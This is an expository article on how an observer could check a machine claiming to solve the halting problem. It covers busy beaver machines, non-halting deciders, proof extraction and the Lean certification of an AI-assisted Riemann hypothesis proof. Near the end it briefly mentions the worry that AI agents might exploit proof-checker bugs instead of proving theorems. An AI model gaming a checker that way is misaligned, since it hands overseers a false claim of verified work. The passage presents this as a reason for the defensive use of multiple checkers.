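# How to Check the Answers of a Machine That Claims to Solve the Halting Problem

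## The halting problem and what the device claims to do

A hypercomputer is a hypothetical machine that computes something no ordinary computer could, no matter how much memory or time it had. The standard example is the halting problem, the problem of determining from the text of any program whether it eventually stops or runs forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. Physicists, logicians and philosophers have nonetheless described machines that would, though nobody has built one. In 1958 the logician Martin Davis, later a prominent critic of hypercomputation, wondered whether extraterrestrial visitors might one day present us with such a machine. Leitsch, Schachner and Svozil (2007) take up this possibility in *How to acknowledge hypercomputation?* and ask how anyone would test the machine. This report calls the machine the device and whoever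 checks it the observer, and considers what an observer with only ordinary computers could find out.

### Machines and programs

A Turing machine is a deliberately simple model of computation. It has a tape divided into squares, each holding one symbol from a fixed finite alphabet, and a head positioned over one square at a time. The machine is in one of finitely many internal states, and each state has a short list of instructions of the form "if the head is over this symbol, replace it with that one, move one square left or right, and go to that state." When no instruction applies, the machine halts, and whatever is on the tape is its output. The tape is endless, but Ord points out in the 2002 survey *Hypercomputation* that it is enough to add blank squares whenever the machine runs out. Ord's first example reads a row of ones and leaves a single 1 if their number is even and a blank tape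 if it is odd. Two states are enough to track the parity.

The Church-Turing thesis is the reason a Turing machine, though simple, can stand for computing in general. It claims that a Turing machine can carry out every effective method. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), a method is effective if it consists of finitely many exact instructions, produces its result in finitely many steps, and can be followed by a person using only pencil and paper and no ingenuity. The thesis has no proof because "effective method" is an informal notion, but Alonzo Church's quite different definition of computability picks out exactly the same functions as Turing's. The thesis concerns what a person can compute by rote, not what physics allows, so a working hypercomputer would not refute it.

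Turing also described a universal machine, which reads a description of any other Turing machine from its tape and simulates that machine. A laptop is a universal machine with finite memory. The description on the tape is a program in the modern sense, a finite piece of text, and one program can take the text of another as its input.

### A program whose fate nobody knows

Most short programs are easy to predict, but the one below, which looks for an odd perfect number, is not. A number is perfect when it equals the sum of its divisors other than itself, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3 does. Every perfect number found so far is even.

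1. Set *n* to 3.
2. Add up the divisors of *n* that are smaller than *n*.
3. If the sum equals *n*, stop.
4. Otherwise add 2 to *n* and go back to step 2.

The program halts if and only if an odd perfect number exists. Wang and Zelinsky (2026), in *Strongly Pseudoperfect Numbers*, still count the existence of odd perfect numbers among the oldest unsolved problems. That status needs checking because *OpenFrontiers* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2026) lists 110 research problems in mathematics that people and AI systems resolved in 2026 alone, but this problem is not among them.

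Mathematicians know a fair amount about how the run would go. Pascal Ochem and Michaël Rao proved that any odd perfect number exceeds 10<sup>1500</sup>. *Certified Minimal-Prime Branch Closures for Odd Perfect Numbers* (Mantovanelli, 2026) cites this bound and presents new computer-checked certificates that exclude every odd perfect number whose smallest prime divisor is 5, 7, 11, 13 or 17. Descartes found a near miss, 198,585,576,189, which equals 3² · 7² · 11² · 13² · 22021. The usual formula for the sum of divisors makes this number perfect if 22021 is treated as a prime. But 22021 is 19² · 61, so the program adds up the true divisors, finds the wrong total and moves on to the next number.

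Other famous questions can also be posed as halting questions. For one particular universal computer, Leitsch and colleagues give 3,484 bits as the size of a program that would settle Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) if we knew whether it halts. They give 7,780 bits for the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how the primes are distributed. A proof found with the help of AI in November 2026 established the Riemann hypothesis, so a program that searches for a counterexample to it runs forever. A device that answered halting questions correctly would have given the same answer without the proof.

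### Turing's contradiction

Suppose a program H could correctly determine whether any program halts on any input. Then anyone could write a second program, Contrary, that takes the text of a program P and uses H to determine whether P halts when given its own text as input. Contrary then does the opposite, looping forever if P would halt and halting if P would loop. When run on its own text, Contrary halts if and only if it does not halt, which is a contradiction. Everything in Contrary except H is routine programming, so H cannot exist.

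Turing's proof rules out a single program that is right about all programs, but a program can still be right about a particular case. For example, either the program that prints "halts" or the one that prints "never halts" is right about the search for an odd perfect number, though nobody knows which. The proof also does not rule out the device. If H is not a program, then Contrary, which contains H, is not a program either, so whether Contrary halts is not a question H is supposed to answer.

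### Oracles and hypercomputers

A halting oracle is an idealized source that answers every halting question correctly. Logicians stipulate that it is right and study what would follow. The device, by contrast, is a physical object, and the observer wants to know whether it behaves like a halting oracle. "Hypercomputer" is the wider term for any device, real or imagined, that computes a function no Turing machine computes. There are many such functions, and the halting function is the best known. Ord argues by counting that some functions have no program, because all programs can be put in one list but no list contains all functions from whole numbers to whole numbers.

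Leitsch and colleagues define a hypercomputer by its behaviour alone, because a device of unknown origin may come with no intelligible explanation of how it works. Their black box is a set of triples, each containing an input, an output and the time taken, with at least one output for every input. The box is a strong hypercomputer if no Turing machine computes the relation between inputs and outputs. A device that really solves the halting problem is therefore a strong hypercomputer. A weak hypercomputer is faster than every Turing machine on a problem that Turing machines can solve. A box would qualify as weak if it solved in polynomial time (a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length) a problem for which every program needs exponential time.

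Proposals for building such a device fall into a few families. An accelerating machine takes one second for its first step, half a second for the second, a quarter for the third, and so on, so it completes infinitely many steps in two seconds. Relativistic schemes send an ordinary computer along a path through curved spacetime on which it has unlimited time to run, while an observer on a different path can receive its signal after a finite wait. Analogue devices of infinite precision would hold an uncomputable number in a physical quantity, such as a length or a voltage, and read off its digits. Quantum schemes would encode the problem in a system with infinitely many possible states and measure the state it settles into. Ord argues that the failure of clever people to find a workable design is poor evidence that none exists. Five years later, Leitsch and colleagues knew of no test of actual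 infinity in nature, let alone any application of it.

### Why "halts" and "never halts" differ

The device gives one of two answers, and they are very different kinds of statement. Write *T*(*p*, *t*) for "program *p* has stopped by step *t*". An ordinary computer can always settle *T*(*p*, *t*), by running *p* for *t* steps and looking. In these terms:

- "*p* halts" means that *T*(*p*, *t*) is true for some *t*.
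- "*p* never halts" means that *T*(*p*, *t*) is false for every *t*.

If the search for an odd perfect number halts, it halts at a particular step, and that step number is a witness, a finite piece of evidence that a computer can check. If the search never halts, no stage of the run reveals it. Many open problems have this asymmetry. Of the 90 that Yao and colleagues list as still open, they mark 38 for which one finite object would settle one direction. An example is the perfect cuboid, a rectangular box whose edges and diagonals all have whole-number lengths. Finding one would prove that such boxes exist, but no number of failed attempts would prove that they don't.

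In computability theory, RE (for "recursively enumerable") is the class of questions whose "yes" a computer can confirm in finite time, and coRE is the class whose "no" it can confirm. "Does this program halt?" is in RE, because a computer can run the program and wait for it to halt. "Does this program run forever?" is in coRE, because seeing the program halt confirms a "no". A computer could decide any question in both classes by searching for a "yes" and a "no" side by side until one search finished. Turing showed that no computer can decide the halting problem, so the problem is not in coRE, and no general method can confirm "never halts" whenever it is true. Some programs can still be proved to run forever, because one finite proof can cover infinitely many steps.

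Ord describes how far an ordinary computer can get on the halting problem by continuing to run programs. Every program starts with a 0 beside it on a list. The computer runs the programs in rotation, a few steps of each at a time, always bringing in new ones, and changes a program's 0 to a 1 when that program halts. Every 1 is final, and every program that halts eventually gets one. A program still marked 0 may never halt or may not have halted yet, and the list doesn't show which.

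No computable rule can give every program a deadline, meaning a number of steps after which the program will never halt if it has not halted already. With such a rule, one could decide the halting problem by running each program up to its deadline and checking whether it had halted. Leitsch and colleagues prove a corresponding result about proofs. When the provable statements of a system form an undecidable set, no computable function of a statement's length bounds the length of its shortest proof. The observer therefore cannot work out in advance how long to wait for a program to stop or for a proof to appear.

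### Three claims about the device

Someone who says the device works may mean that a particular answer is right, that all its answers are right, or that it does something no Turing machine could do. One of these claims can be true while another is false.

Suppose the device answers "never halts" for a program that searches for an odd perfect number. A proof in number theory that no such number exists would show that the answer is right, however the device works. But even a million right answers would not show that the device can do more than a Turing machine, because an ordinary program could store them all in a table.

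If all the device's answers are right, then by Turing's theorem it does something no Turing machine could do. But a device can do something no Turing machine could do and still give wrong answers. Imagine a box that tosses a fair coin for each new program, answers "halts" or "never halts" accordingly, and records the answer so that it can repeat it if asked again. Programs can produce only countably many of the possible infinite lists of answers, so a random list has probability zero of being one of them. With probability one, then, the box is a strong hypercomputer under the definition above, even though it is wrong about half the time. A device that was wrong about exactly one program would not be a halting oracle either, but it would still do something no Turing machine could do. If a program could reproduce its answers, correcting the one wrong answer would give a program that solves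 the halting problem, which Turing's theorem rules out.

The claim that all the device's answers are correct covers infinitely many cases, but an observer sees only finitely many. Leitsch and colleagues regard this as the ultimate barrier to verifying a hypercomputer from the outside.

### Two versions of the observer

How much the observer can do depends on whether "ordinary computation" includes computations that are possible in principle but too long to carry out in practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of truth tables, which test whether a formula of propositional logic is true under every assignment of true and false to its variables. The method works in principle for every formula, but a formula with 100 variables needs a table of about 10<sup>30</sup> rows.

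The idealized observer can run any program for any finite number of steps, using as much paper as needed, but cannot complete an infinite run and report the result. The practical observer has the same abilities but only a feasible amount of time, which theorists usually take to mean polynomial time.

Suppose the device answers "halts" for the search for an odd perfect number. If the answer is right, the idealized observer can confirm it just by running the program until it halts. The practical observer, even with a machine that tested 10<sup>24</sup> candidates a second, would need more than 10<sup>1475</sup> seconds to get past the range that Ochem and Rao have already excluded. The universe is about 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> seconds old. The practical observer therefore needs more from the device than its answer. This could be the odd perfect number itself, with its prime factors, or a set of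 replies in an interactive proof. In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited computing power uses random coin flips to question a powerful prover it does not trust.

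## Checking the answer "halts"

When the device answers "halts" for a program, the obvious check is to run the program and wait. If the answer is right, the observer will see the program stop after finitely many steps.

If the answer is wrong, the program runs forever. No computable rule gives a deadline for every program, so in general the observer can never conclude that the answer was false.

### Asking for the step

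The observer can require the device to give the halting step as a witness. If the device gives step *n*, the observer runs the program for *n* steps. If the program halts at exactly that step, the run confirms the answer. Otherwise, the run shows in finite time that the device's claim is false. A wrong step number proves that the device makes mistakes, but not that the program runs forever, since the program may halt at some other step.

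The device only answers "halts" or "never halts", so the observer has to find the claimed number of steps by asking about other programs. For a program *p* and a number *m*, the observer can write a new program that runs *p* for *m* steps, halts if *p* has halted by then, and otherwise loops forever. Asking whether the new program halts is equivalent to asking whether *p* halts within *m* steps. The observer asks this for *m* = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on until the device answers "halts". The claimed number then lies between the last two values of *m*, and the observer finds it by repeatedly asking about the midpoint of the remaining range.

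An ordinary computer could answer each of these bounded questions by running *p* for *m* steps, but the device's first yes tells us when to stop doubling the bound. If its original "halts" was false, the device might say yes to some bound, and running *p* for that many steps would show that this yes was wrong. Or it might say no to every bound, and the doubling would never end. This loophole matters later for testing the device as a whole.

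### Fifty-two questions about a five-state machine

A good program to try this on is the five-state busy beaver champion. In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó asked how long a Turing machine with *n* states and two symbols can run on a blank tape before halting. The maximum, *S*(*n*), is a busy beaver value. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine in 1989 that halts after 47,176,870 steps, and Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, proved that no five-state machine that halts runs longer. This is the whole machine:

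| State | Reading 0 | Reading 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1RB | 1LC |
| B | 1RC | 1RB |
| C | 1RD | 0LE |
| D | 1LA | 1LD |
| E | (none) | 0LA |

The entry 1RB means "write 1, move right, go to state B". The machine starts in state A on a tape of zeros and halts when it first reads a 0 in state E, because it has no instruction for that case.

The observer's first 26 questions, with bounds from 2<sup>0</sup> to 2<sup>25</sup> = 33,554,432, all get the answer no. The 27th, with the bound 2<sup>26</sup> = 67,108,864, gets a yes. That leaves 2<sup>25</sup> possible steps, which 25 halving questions narrow to exactly one.

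| Question | "Does it halt within ... steps?" | Answer | Steps still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 50,331,648 | yes | 33,554,433 to 50,331,648 |
| 29 | 41,943,040 | no | 41,943,041 to 50,331,648 |
| 30 | 46,137,344 | no | 46,137,345 to 50,331,648 |
| 31 | 48,234,496 | yes | 46,137,345 to 48,234,496 |
| ... | ... | ... | ... |
| 52 | 47,176,869 | no | 47,176,870 |

Doubling the halting step adds only two questions. The observer could also skip the halving and run the machine up to the bound from question 27, but finding the exact step is a stricter test, because an answer that is off by one is false.

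For that reason, the observer and the device must count steps in the same way. Blanchard and colleagues count the final attempt to follow a missing instruction as a step. Donald Lynn reported that a six-state machine he found in 1972 ran for 522 steps, but BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* gives 521 and attributes the difference to either a mistake or a different stopping convention.

A modern computer can easily run 47 million steps. In their proof of *S*(5), Blanchard and colleagues confirmed by plain simulation that 183 long-running machines halt. Their result also means the observer knows how long to wait for machines of this size. A five-state machine that started on a blank tape and is still running after 47,176,870 steps will never halt, so the observer can reject a false "halts" without asking for a witness. Each value of *S*(*n*) needs its own proof, because no program can compute them all.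 If one could, we could decide whether a machine of any size halts by running it for *S*(*n*) steps.

### Runs that nobody can wait for

Nobody knows *S*(6). At the end of October 2026, BusyBeaverWiki listed 1,303 six-state machines not yet known to halt or run forever. Contributors had run all of them for at least 10<sup>13</sup> steps, more than 200,000 times as long as the five-state champion runs. If the device said "halts" for one of these machines, the observer would have to run it even longer to see it halt.

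How much further is hard to convey. The longest known six-state run was 436 steps in 1964 and more than 10<sup>36,534</sup> in 2010. In June 2025 a contributor who goes by mxdys found the machine that still holds the record. It halts, but only after more than

10↑↑(10↑↑(10↑↑8)) steps.

The double arrow stands for a tower of powers. For example, 10↑↑3 is 10 to the power 10<sup>10</sup>, which is a 1 followed by ten billion zeros. The number of digits in 10↑↑4 exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe. The innermost part of the bound, 10↑↑8, is a tower of eight tens. Its value is the height of a second tower, and the value of the second is the height of a third. Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025) calls it physically impossible to write such numbers out in standard notation.

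The idealized observer can still run this machine to the end, because the number of steps is finite. Anyone else would take too long even to ask the questions, because doubling needs about log<sub>2</sub> *n* questions to reach step *n*, and taking the logarithm of a tower of tens removes only about one ten from it.

Bounds that grow faster solve that part of the problem. A triple arrow repeats the double arrow just as the double arrow repeats exponentiation, so 2↑↑↑3 is 2↑↑(2↑↑2), or 65,536. The record machine's page, BusyBeaverWiki's *1RB1RA_1RC1RZ_1LD0RF_1RA0LE_0LD1RC_1RA0RE* (the title is its instruction table on one line), places its halting time between 2↑↑↑5 and 2↑↑↑6. An observer who asked "does it halt within 2↑↑↑*k* steps?" for *k* = 1, 2, 3 and up would get the first yes at *k* = 6. That bound can be written in a few symbols, but no physical computer could run the machine long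 enough to check it.

### A proof in place of the run

Yet people know that this machine halts, because they have a proof. The analysis by mxdys describes the tape at certain moments by five numbers, here called *L*, *c*, *m*, *a* and *b*, and shows that long stretches of the run follow three rules:

1. While *c* is above 0, subtract 1 from *c*, add *b* + 2 to *a* (or *b* + 1 if *m* is 0), replace *b* by 2<sup>*b*</sup> − 1, and move *m* one place along the cycle 2, 1, 0, 2, 1, 0.
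2. When *c* is 0 and *m* is 1, set *c* to (2<sup>*L*+2</sup> − 1) · 2<sup>*a*</sup> − 1, add *a* + 2 to *L*, copy *b* into *a*, replace *b* by 2<sup>*b*</sup> − 1, and set *m* to 2.
3. When *c* is 0 and *m* is 0, halt.

The machine soon reaches the values *L* = 3, *c* = 7, *m* = 2, *a* = 6 and *b* = 63. Then *c* counts down to 0, and the remainder when its starting value is divided by 3 determines what happens next. If the remainder is 1, the countdown ends at *m* = 1 and rule 2 starts another countdown. If it is 2, the countdown ends at *m* = 0 and the machine halts.

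A reader can work out these remainders by hand, because an odd power of 2 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and an even power leaves remainder 1.

- **First countdown.** It starts from 7, which leaves remainder 1, so rule 2 applies. By then *a* is odd, because it began at 6 and the seven passes added seven odd values of *b* and a further 12.
- **Second countdown.** It starts from 31 · 2<sup>*a*</sup> − 1. Since *a* is odd, this also leaves remainder 1, and rule 2 applies again. *L* is now the old *a* plus 5, an even number.
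- **Third countdown.** It starts from (2<sup>*L*+2</sup> − 1) · 2<sup>*a*</sup> − 1 with the new values. Because *L* + 2 is even, the bracket is a multiple of 3, so the whole expression leaves remainder 2 and the machine halts.

The countdowns are very long because every pass adds another level to a tower of twos, and the second and third start from enormous values of *c*. The argument doesn't require working through them, but it depends on the three rules being correct, which mxdys proved in Rocq (formerly Coq), a program that checks every step of a formal proof. The proof is about a thousand lines long, so a laptop can check it.

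Other record machines have a similar structure. Shawn Ligocki, another contributor, explains in a comment on Scott Aaronson's *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* that each one computes a fast-growing function, tests a remainder, and either halts or repeats. The function is roughly multiplication for the five-state champion, exponentiation for the six-state record of 2022, and a tower of powers for the current one. The 2022 machine runs for more than 10↑↑15 steps. Ligocki notes in a comment on Aaronson's *Busy Beaver Updates* that the proof that it halts used Euler's totient theorem, a result in number theory that helps to find remainders of huge powers.

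Sometimes nobody has a proof that a machine halts. BusyBeaverWiki's *1RB0LD_1RC1RA_1LD0RB_1LE1LA_1RF0RC_---1RE* describes a six-state machine whose run works like a series of coin tosses. The machine repeatedly counts down from a number, and each countdown ends in one of two positions that seem equally likely. It halts if it reaches one of them, but the first three countdowns ended in the other. The next starts from a number with 39,991 digits, so direct simulation is no longer practical. If later outcomes behave like fair tosses, the machine is practically certain to halt. But Blanchard and colleagues warn that bad probabilistic models can predict certain halting for machines that provably never halt. If the device answered "halts" for this machine, the answer would match the heuristic's prediction, but nobody could currently confirm the answer.

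The observer could try to get a proof from the device. A program can list all proofs of up to 2<sup>*k*</sup> symbols and halt if one of them shows that *p* halts. The observer can ask whether this program halts for increasing values of *k* to learn how long a proof to expect. The observer can then get the proof symbol by symbol through questions such as "is there a proof that begins with this symbol?"

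### How long a proof can be

Whether this helps depends on the length of the proof. By the theorem of Leitsch and colleagues mentioned earlier, that length has no computable bound. This holds for any formal system that proves "*p* halts" for exactly the programs that halt. Standard arithmetic is such a system if its axioms are true, because a written-out run can serve as a proof.

Now suppose some computable function *g* guaranteed a proof of at most *g*(*n*) symbols for every halting program of length *n*. The observer could then do the following:

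1. Given a program *p* of length *n*, compute *g*(*n*).
2. List every proof of at most *g*(*n*) symbols. The alphabet is finite, so the list is finite too.
3. If the list contains a proof that *p* halts, answer "halts". Otherwise answer "never halts".

This procedure would solve the halting problem on an ordinary computer, which is impossible, so *g* does not exist. For any computable bound, even 10↑↑*n*, there is a length *n* at which some halting program has no proof of halting within the bound. The record machine has a short proof because its run follows a simple pattern, but other programs need not follow such a pattern.

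A program can even be designed so that it halts but has no short proof that it does. The program searches all proofs of up to *N* symbols in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, for a proof that the program itself halts, where *N* is a huge number such as 10↑↑10. If it finds one, it loops forever; otherwise, it halts. If such a proof existed, the program would find it and loop forever. The steps of that search would then give a ZFC proof that the program doesn't halt, so ZFC would contradict itself. Therefore, if ZFC is consistent, the program halts, but every ZFC proof that it halts is longer than *N* symbols.

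The reasoning in that paragraph is short only because it assumes that ZFC is consistent, which ZFC cannot prove if it is consistent. A commenter on Aaronson's post notes that short programs of this kind are easy to prove halting with this assumption, but that the shortest proof without it is about as long as the program's run. Adding the assumption as an axiom helps with this program but not in general, because the theorem also applies to the stronger system.

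Leitsch and colleagues conclude that an observer cannot expect the device to give a full proof for every answer. Even a perfectly reliable device might need more time to write out a proof than a practical observer has to read it. In theory, however, two separated devices that share entanglement could confirm "halts" without the observer running the program or reading a written proof.

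## Checking the answer "never halts"

If the device answers "never halts" and is right, running the program will never confirm it. The observer needs a certificate, a finite text that shows the program runs forever and that an ordinary computer can check. Many programs that run forever have one, but no system of certificates covers them all.

### Why certificates cannot cover every program

Suppose a checking program V reads a program *p* and a proposed certificate, and always finishes by accepting or rejecting. Suppose also that V accepts some certificate for every program that runs forever and none for any program that halts. The observer could then decide the halting problem by alternating between running *p* for one more step and giving V the next finite text as a certificate, until *p* halted or V accepted. Turing's theorem rules this out, so V cannot exist. A checker that never certifies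 a halting program must therefore miss infinitely many programs that run forever. If it missed only finitely many, adding a table of those programs would turn it into V.

Anyone who has a checker can write a program that it misses. This program, called Gap, goes through all finite texts, tries each one as a certificate for Gap itself, and halts as soon as the checker accepts one. (There are standard ways to give a program access to its own text.) If Gap halted, the checker would have certified a halting program. So if the checker never makes that mistake, Gap runs forever and has no certificate. This argument proves that Gap never halts, and the observer could extend the checker to accept it as a certificate, but the same construction would then give a new program that the extended checker misses.

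### Finding loops

Partial methods can still settle many cases. *Turing machines deciders, part I* (Blanchard, Deka and colleagues, 2025) defines a decider as a program that takes a Turing machine and outputs HALT, NONHALT or UNKNOWN. Deciders are consistent with Turing's theorem because they may answer UNKNOWN. The Busy Beaver Challenge, the online collaboration that determined *S*(5), relied on them.

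There are about 16.7 trillion ways to fill in a five-state instruction table, but the collaboration had to consider only 181,385,789 machines. The enumeration starts with an empty table, runs the machine until it needs a missing instruction, and creates a new machine for each way of filling it in. This avoids counting machines separately when they differ only in instructions they never reach or in the names of their states.

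The simplest way for a machine to run forever is to return to an earlier configuration, with the same state, head position and tape. It must then repeat itself. An example from Blanchard and colleagues has the instruction table 1RB---_0RC0LE_1LD0LA_1LB1RB_1LC1RC, where the dashes mark the missing instruction. If the starting square is number 0, the run continues like this after the first 20 steps:

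| Steps so far | State | Square | Reads | Next action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | B | −2 | 1 | write 0, move left, go to E |
| 21 | E | −3 | 1 | write 1, move right, go to C |
| 22 | C | −2 | 0 | write 1, move left, go to D |
| 23 | D | −3 | 1 | write 1, move right, go to B |
| 24 | B | −2 | 1 | the same as after 20 steps |

Blanchard and colleagues found that the most common behaviour is a loop that drifts along the tape. In one of their examples, the machine repeats the same eight steps, each time two squares further to the right. The decider looks for two identical rounds in a row that both begin with the head at the furthest point it has reached so far in that direction. The tape beyond that point is blank and the symbols behind it come from the round just finished, so the next round must be identical too.

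### Closed sets of configurations

Many machines run forever without looping. This one builds an ever longer block of 1s and runs back and forth across it:

| State | Reading 0 | Reading 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1RB | 1LA |
| B | 1LC | 1RB |
| C | (none) | 1LA |

It halts only if it reads a 0 in state C. To show that this never happens, take all the configurations in which the tape holds a single unbroken block of 1s and the head is in one of these places:

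- in state A, on the block or just to the left of it
- in state B, on the block or just to the right of it
- in state C, on the block

The block may be empty only in state A, which covers the blank tape at the start. Every instruction leads from one of these configurations to another. For example, when the machine is in state B and reaches the 0 to the right of the block, it writes a 1, switches to state C, and moves left onto what was the last 1 of the block. None of the configurations has a 0 under the head in state C, so the machine never halts.

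The stronger deciders all prove that a machine runs forever by finding a set of configurations that contains the starting configuration, contains whatever follows from any of its members in one step, and contains no halting configuration. The set may include configurations that the machine never reaches, which often makes it much easier to describe than the run itself.

The deciders differ in how they describe the set. The n-gram Closed Position Set decider records only which short strings of symbols can appear around the head and on either side of it. Repeated Word List uses patterns such as "this word, at least three times". Finite Automata Reduction uses a finite automaton, a simple machine that reads a string one symbol at a time and whose only memory is which of finitely many states it is in. A weighted version also keeps a running total, so it can compare quantities on the two sides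 of the head.

Blanchard and colleagues give these totals for the five-state machines:

| Method | Never halt | Halt |
|---|---|---|
| Loop detection | 126,994,099 | 48,379,711 |
| n-gram Closed Position Set | 6,005,142 | 0 |
| Repeated Word List | 6,577 | 0 |
| Finite Automata Reduction | 23 | 0 |
| Weighted Finite Automata Reduction | 17 | 0 |
| Running the machine up to 47,176,870 steps | 0 | 183 |
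| Individual proofs | 13 | 0 |
| Reduction to a machine already settled | 24 | 0 |
| Total | 133,005,895 | 48,379,894 |

For the two automaton methods, the final proof contains 40 ready-made certificates and checks them, rather than searching for suitable sets itself. Contributors found most of the weighted ones by brute force and built a few by hand, but the check doesn't depend on where a certificate comes from, so it would be the same for one from the device.

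### The last thirteen machines

Every decider failed on thirteen machines. Georgi Georgiev, who goes by Skelet, had already singled out all of them in 2003. His own program left 43 machines unsolved, and he marked some others as easy to prove by hand.

Five of the thirteen keep three numbers on the tape in a fixed linear relation and would halt if the relation ever failed. Another five run two binary counters and would halt if a counter overflowed at the wrong moment, while the machine was still resetting after an earlier overflow. The other three have nothing in common:

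- **Skelet #1** is a drifting loop, but it takes about 5.42 × 10<sup>51</sup> steps to settle into its pattern, which then repeats every 8,468,569,863 steps. Pavel Kropitz and Shawn Ligocki discovered this with a simulator that skips over predictable stretches of the run.
- **Skelet #10** runs two counters that write each number as a sum of Fibonacci numbers, such as 17 = 13 + 3 + 1. It would halt if the counters got out of step.
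- **Skelet #17** keeps a list of whole numbers and would halt if the first two were 0 and all the rest were even. It was the last five-state machine to fall, and its formal proof is almost 7,000 lines long.

In spring 2024 mxdys released a complete proof in Rocq. The proof first establishes that the deciders are correct and then runs them on all 181,385,789 machines, which takes about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores. A reader who trusts Rocq has to check only a 121-line file with the theorem and its definitions. Allen Brady's 1983 proof for four-state machines required more trust, because he had examined the last cases in long printouts and established "to the author's satisfaction" that they never halt.

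An observer can now check "never halts" for any five-state machine on a blank tape by looking up the machine in the list that Blanchard and colleagues extracted from the proof.

### Asking the device for a proof

For programs that no list covers, the device itself can help to find a proof. The observer chooses a formal system such as ZFC and writes a program, here called Search, that goes through all possible proofs in order of length and halts if it finds one showing that *p* never halts. The observer then asks whether Search halts. If the device answers "halts", further questions reveal the proof. For one that is a million bits long, the count is as follows:

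1. One question asks whether Search halts.
2. Twenty-one questions ask whether there is a proof of at most 1, 2, 4, ..., 1,048,576 bits. Only the last gets a yes.
3. Nineteen halving questions find the exact length of the shortest proof.
4. A million questions find the bits. Each asks whether there is a proof of that length that starts with the bits found so far, followed by a 0. If not, the next bit is 1.

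That makes 1,000,041 questions, which take about 17 minutes at a thousand per second. Without the device, an exhaustive search might have to go through 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> texts.

An ordinary proof checker then examines the result. If it is a valid proof, *p* never halts, and the observer needs to trust only the checker and the consistency of ZFC, not the device. Consistency is enough because, if *p* did halt, a full record of its run would give a ZFC proof that it halts, and ZFC would contradict itself.

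If the device answers that Search never halts, it is claiming that ZFC has no proof that *p* never halts. But *p* may still run forever. The observer can try again with a stronger system, but has so far confirmed neither of the device's two "never halts" answers.

The device may also contradict itself by saying that a proof exists and then spelling out a text that fails the check, in which case at least one of its answers was false. This test doesn't catch a false claim that a proof exists if the device then says no whenever it is asked whether there is a proof within a given length. A false claim that a program halts can go undetected in the same way, if the device says no to every bound on the halting step.

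### The Riemann hypothesis as a halting question

The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeros of the zeta function, whose inputs are complex numbers. In 1976 Martin Davis, Yuri Matiyasevich and Julia Robinson described how to restate it as a claim that a computer can test for one whole number after another. Blanchard and colleagues cite a 744-state Turing machine that halts only if the hypothesis is false. Until November 2026, nobody could have confirmed the answer "never halts" for this machine, because nobody had proved the hypothesis.

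On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that it consisted of 175,187 files with about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a proof assistant like Rocq. Much like the observer, mathematicians had a proof that was too long to read and came from a source whose reasoning they had not followed.

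A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Mathlib is the main library of mathematics written in Lean. The certification used four tests from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to judge such claims when AI has written the code:

1. **Is the statement right?** Mathlib already had a definition of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. It requires every zero of the zeta function to have real part 1/2, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on.
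2. **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof file.
3. **Does it prove that statement?** Two independent tools compared the theorem with a file that contained only the Mathlib version.
4. **Is the proof valid?** Several proof checkers accepted the exported file. This file is inert data, so any malicious code hidden in the original could not affect the result.

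Using several checkers guards against a text that passes only because of a bug in one of them. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding such bugs that year, and that some people worried an agent might exploit one instead of writing a proof. He had not seen an agent do so without being asked.

Breitner's own checker, con-leche, comes with a proof that anything it accepts has a model in set theory. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) points out that this assumes the set theory is consistent, and that a bug in the compiler could still cause errors. Lean therefore also includes a translation of con-leche into the programming language Rust, whose compiler is unlikely to have the same bug.

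The size of the exported file indicates roughly how many questions the device would have had to answer. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists it at 61,570,595,788 bytes, or about 493 billion bits. At a million questions a second, extracting it would take almost six days. Asking for the proof in compressed form, which is 7.7 gigabytes, would cut this to about 17 hours. Con-leche needed only 3 minutes and 15 seconds to check the proof on 64 processor threads.

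These numbers are upper limits, because the observer's questions would lead to the shortest proof. On 25 November Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein reports that six checkers accepted it.

Understanding the proof takes longer than checking it, but the observer only needs to know that the theorem is true. Rubinstein's draft guide for human readers, dated 22 November, is 265 pages long and still relies on thirteen statements that it does not prove outright.

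The Lean theorem is about the zeta function, not a Turing machine, so to confirm the device's answer, the observer also needs a proof that the 744-state machine halts only if the Riemann hypothesis is false. A proof of this kind exists in Lean for a 25-state machine that halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false.

### An open case and an unprovable one

No comparable proof exists for Antihydra, a six-state machine discovered in June 2024, according to BusyBeaverWiki. Its behaviour depends on a sequence that starts at 8. Each even number *x* is followed by 3*x*/2 and each odd number *x* by (3*x* − 1)/2, so the sequence begins 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135. Antihydra halts if and only if, at some point in the sequence, there have been more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones.

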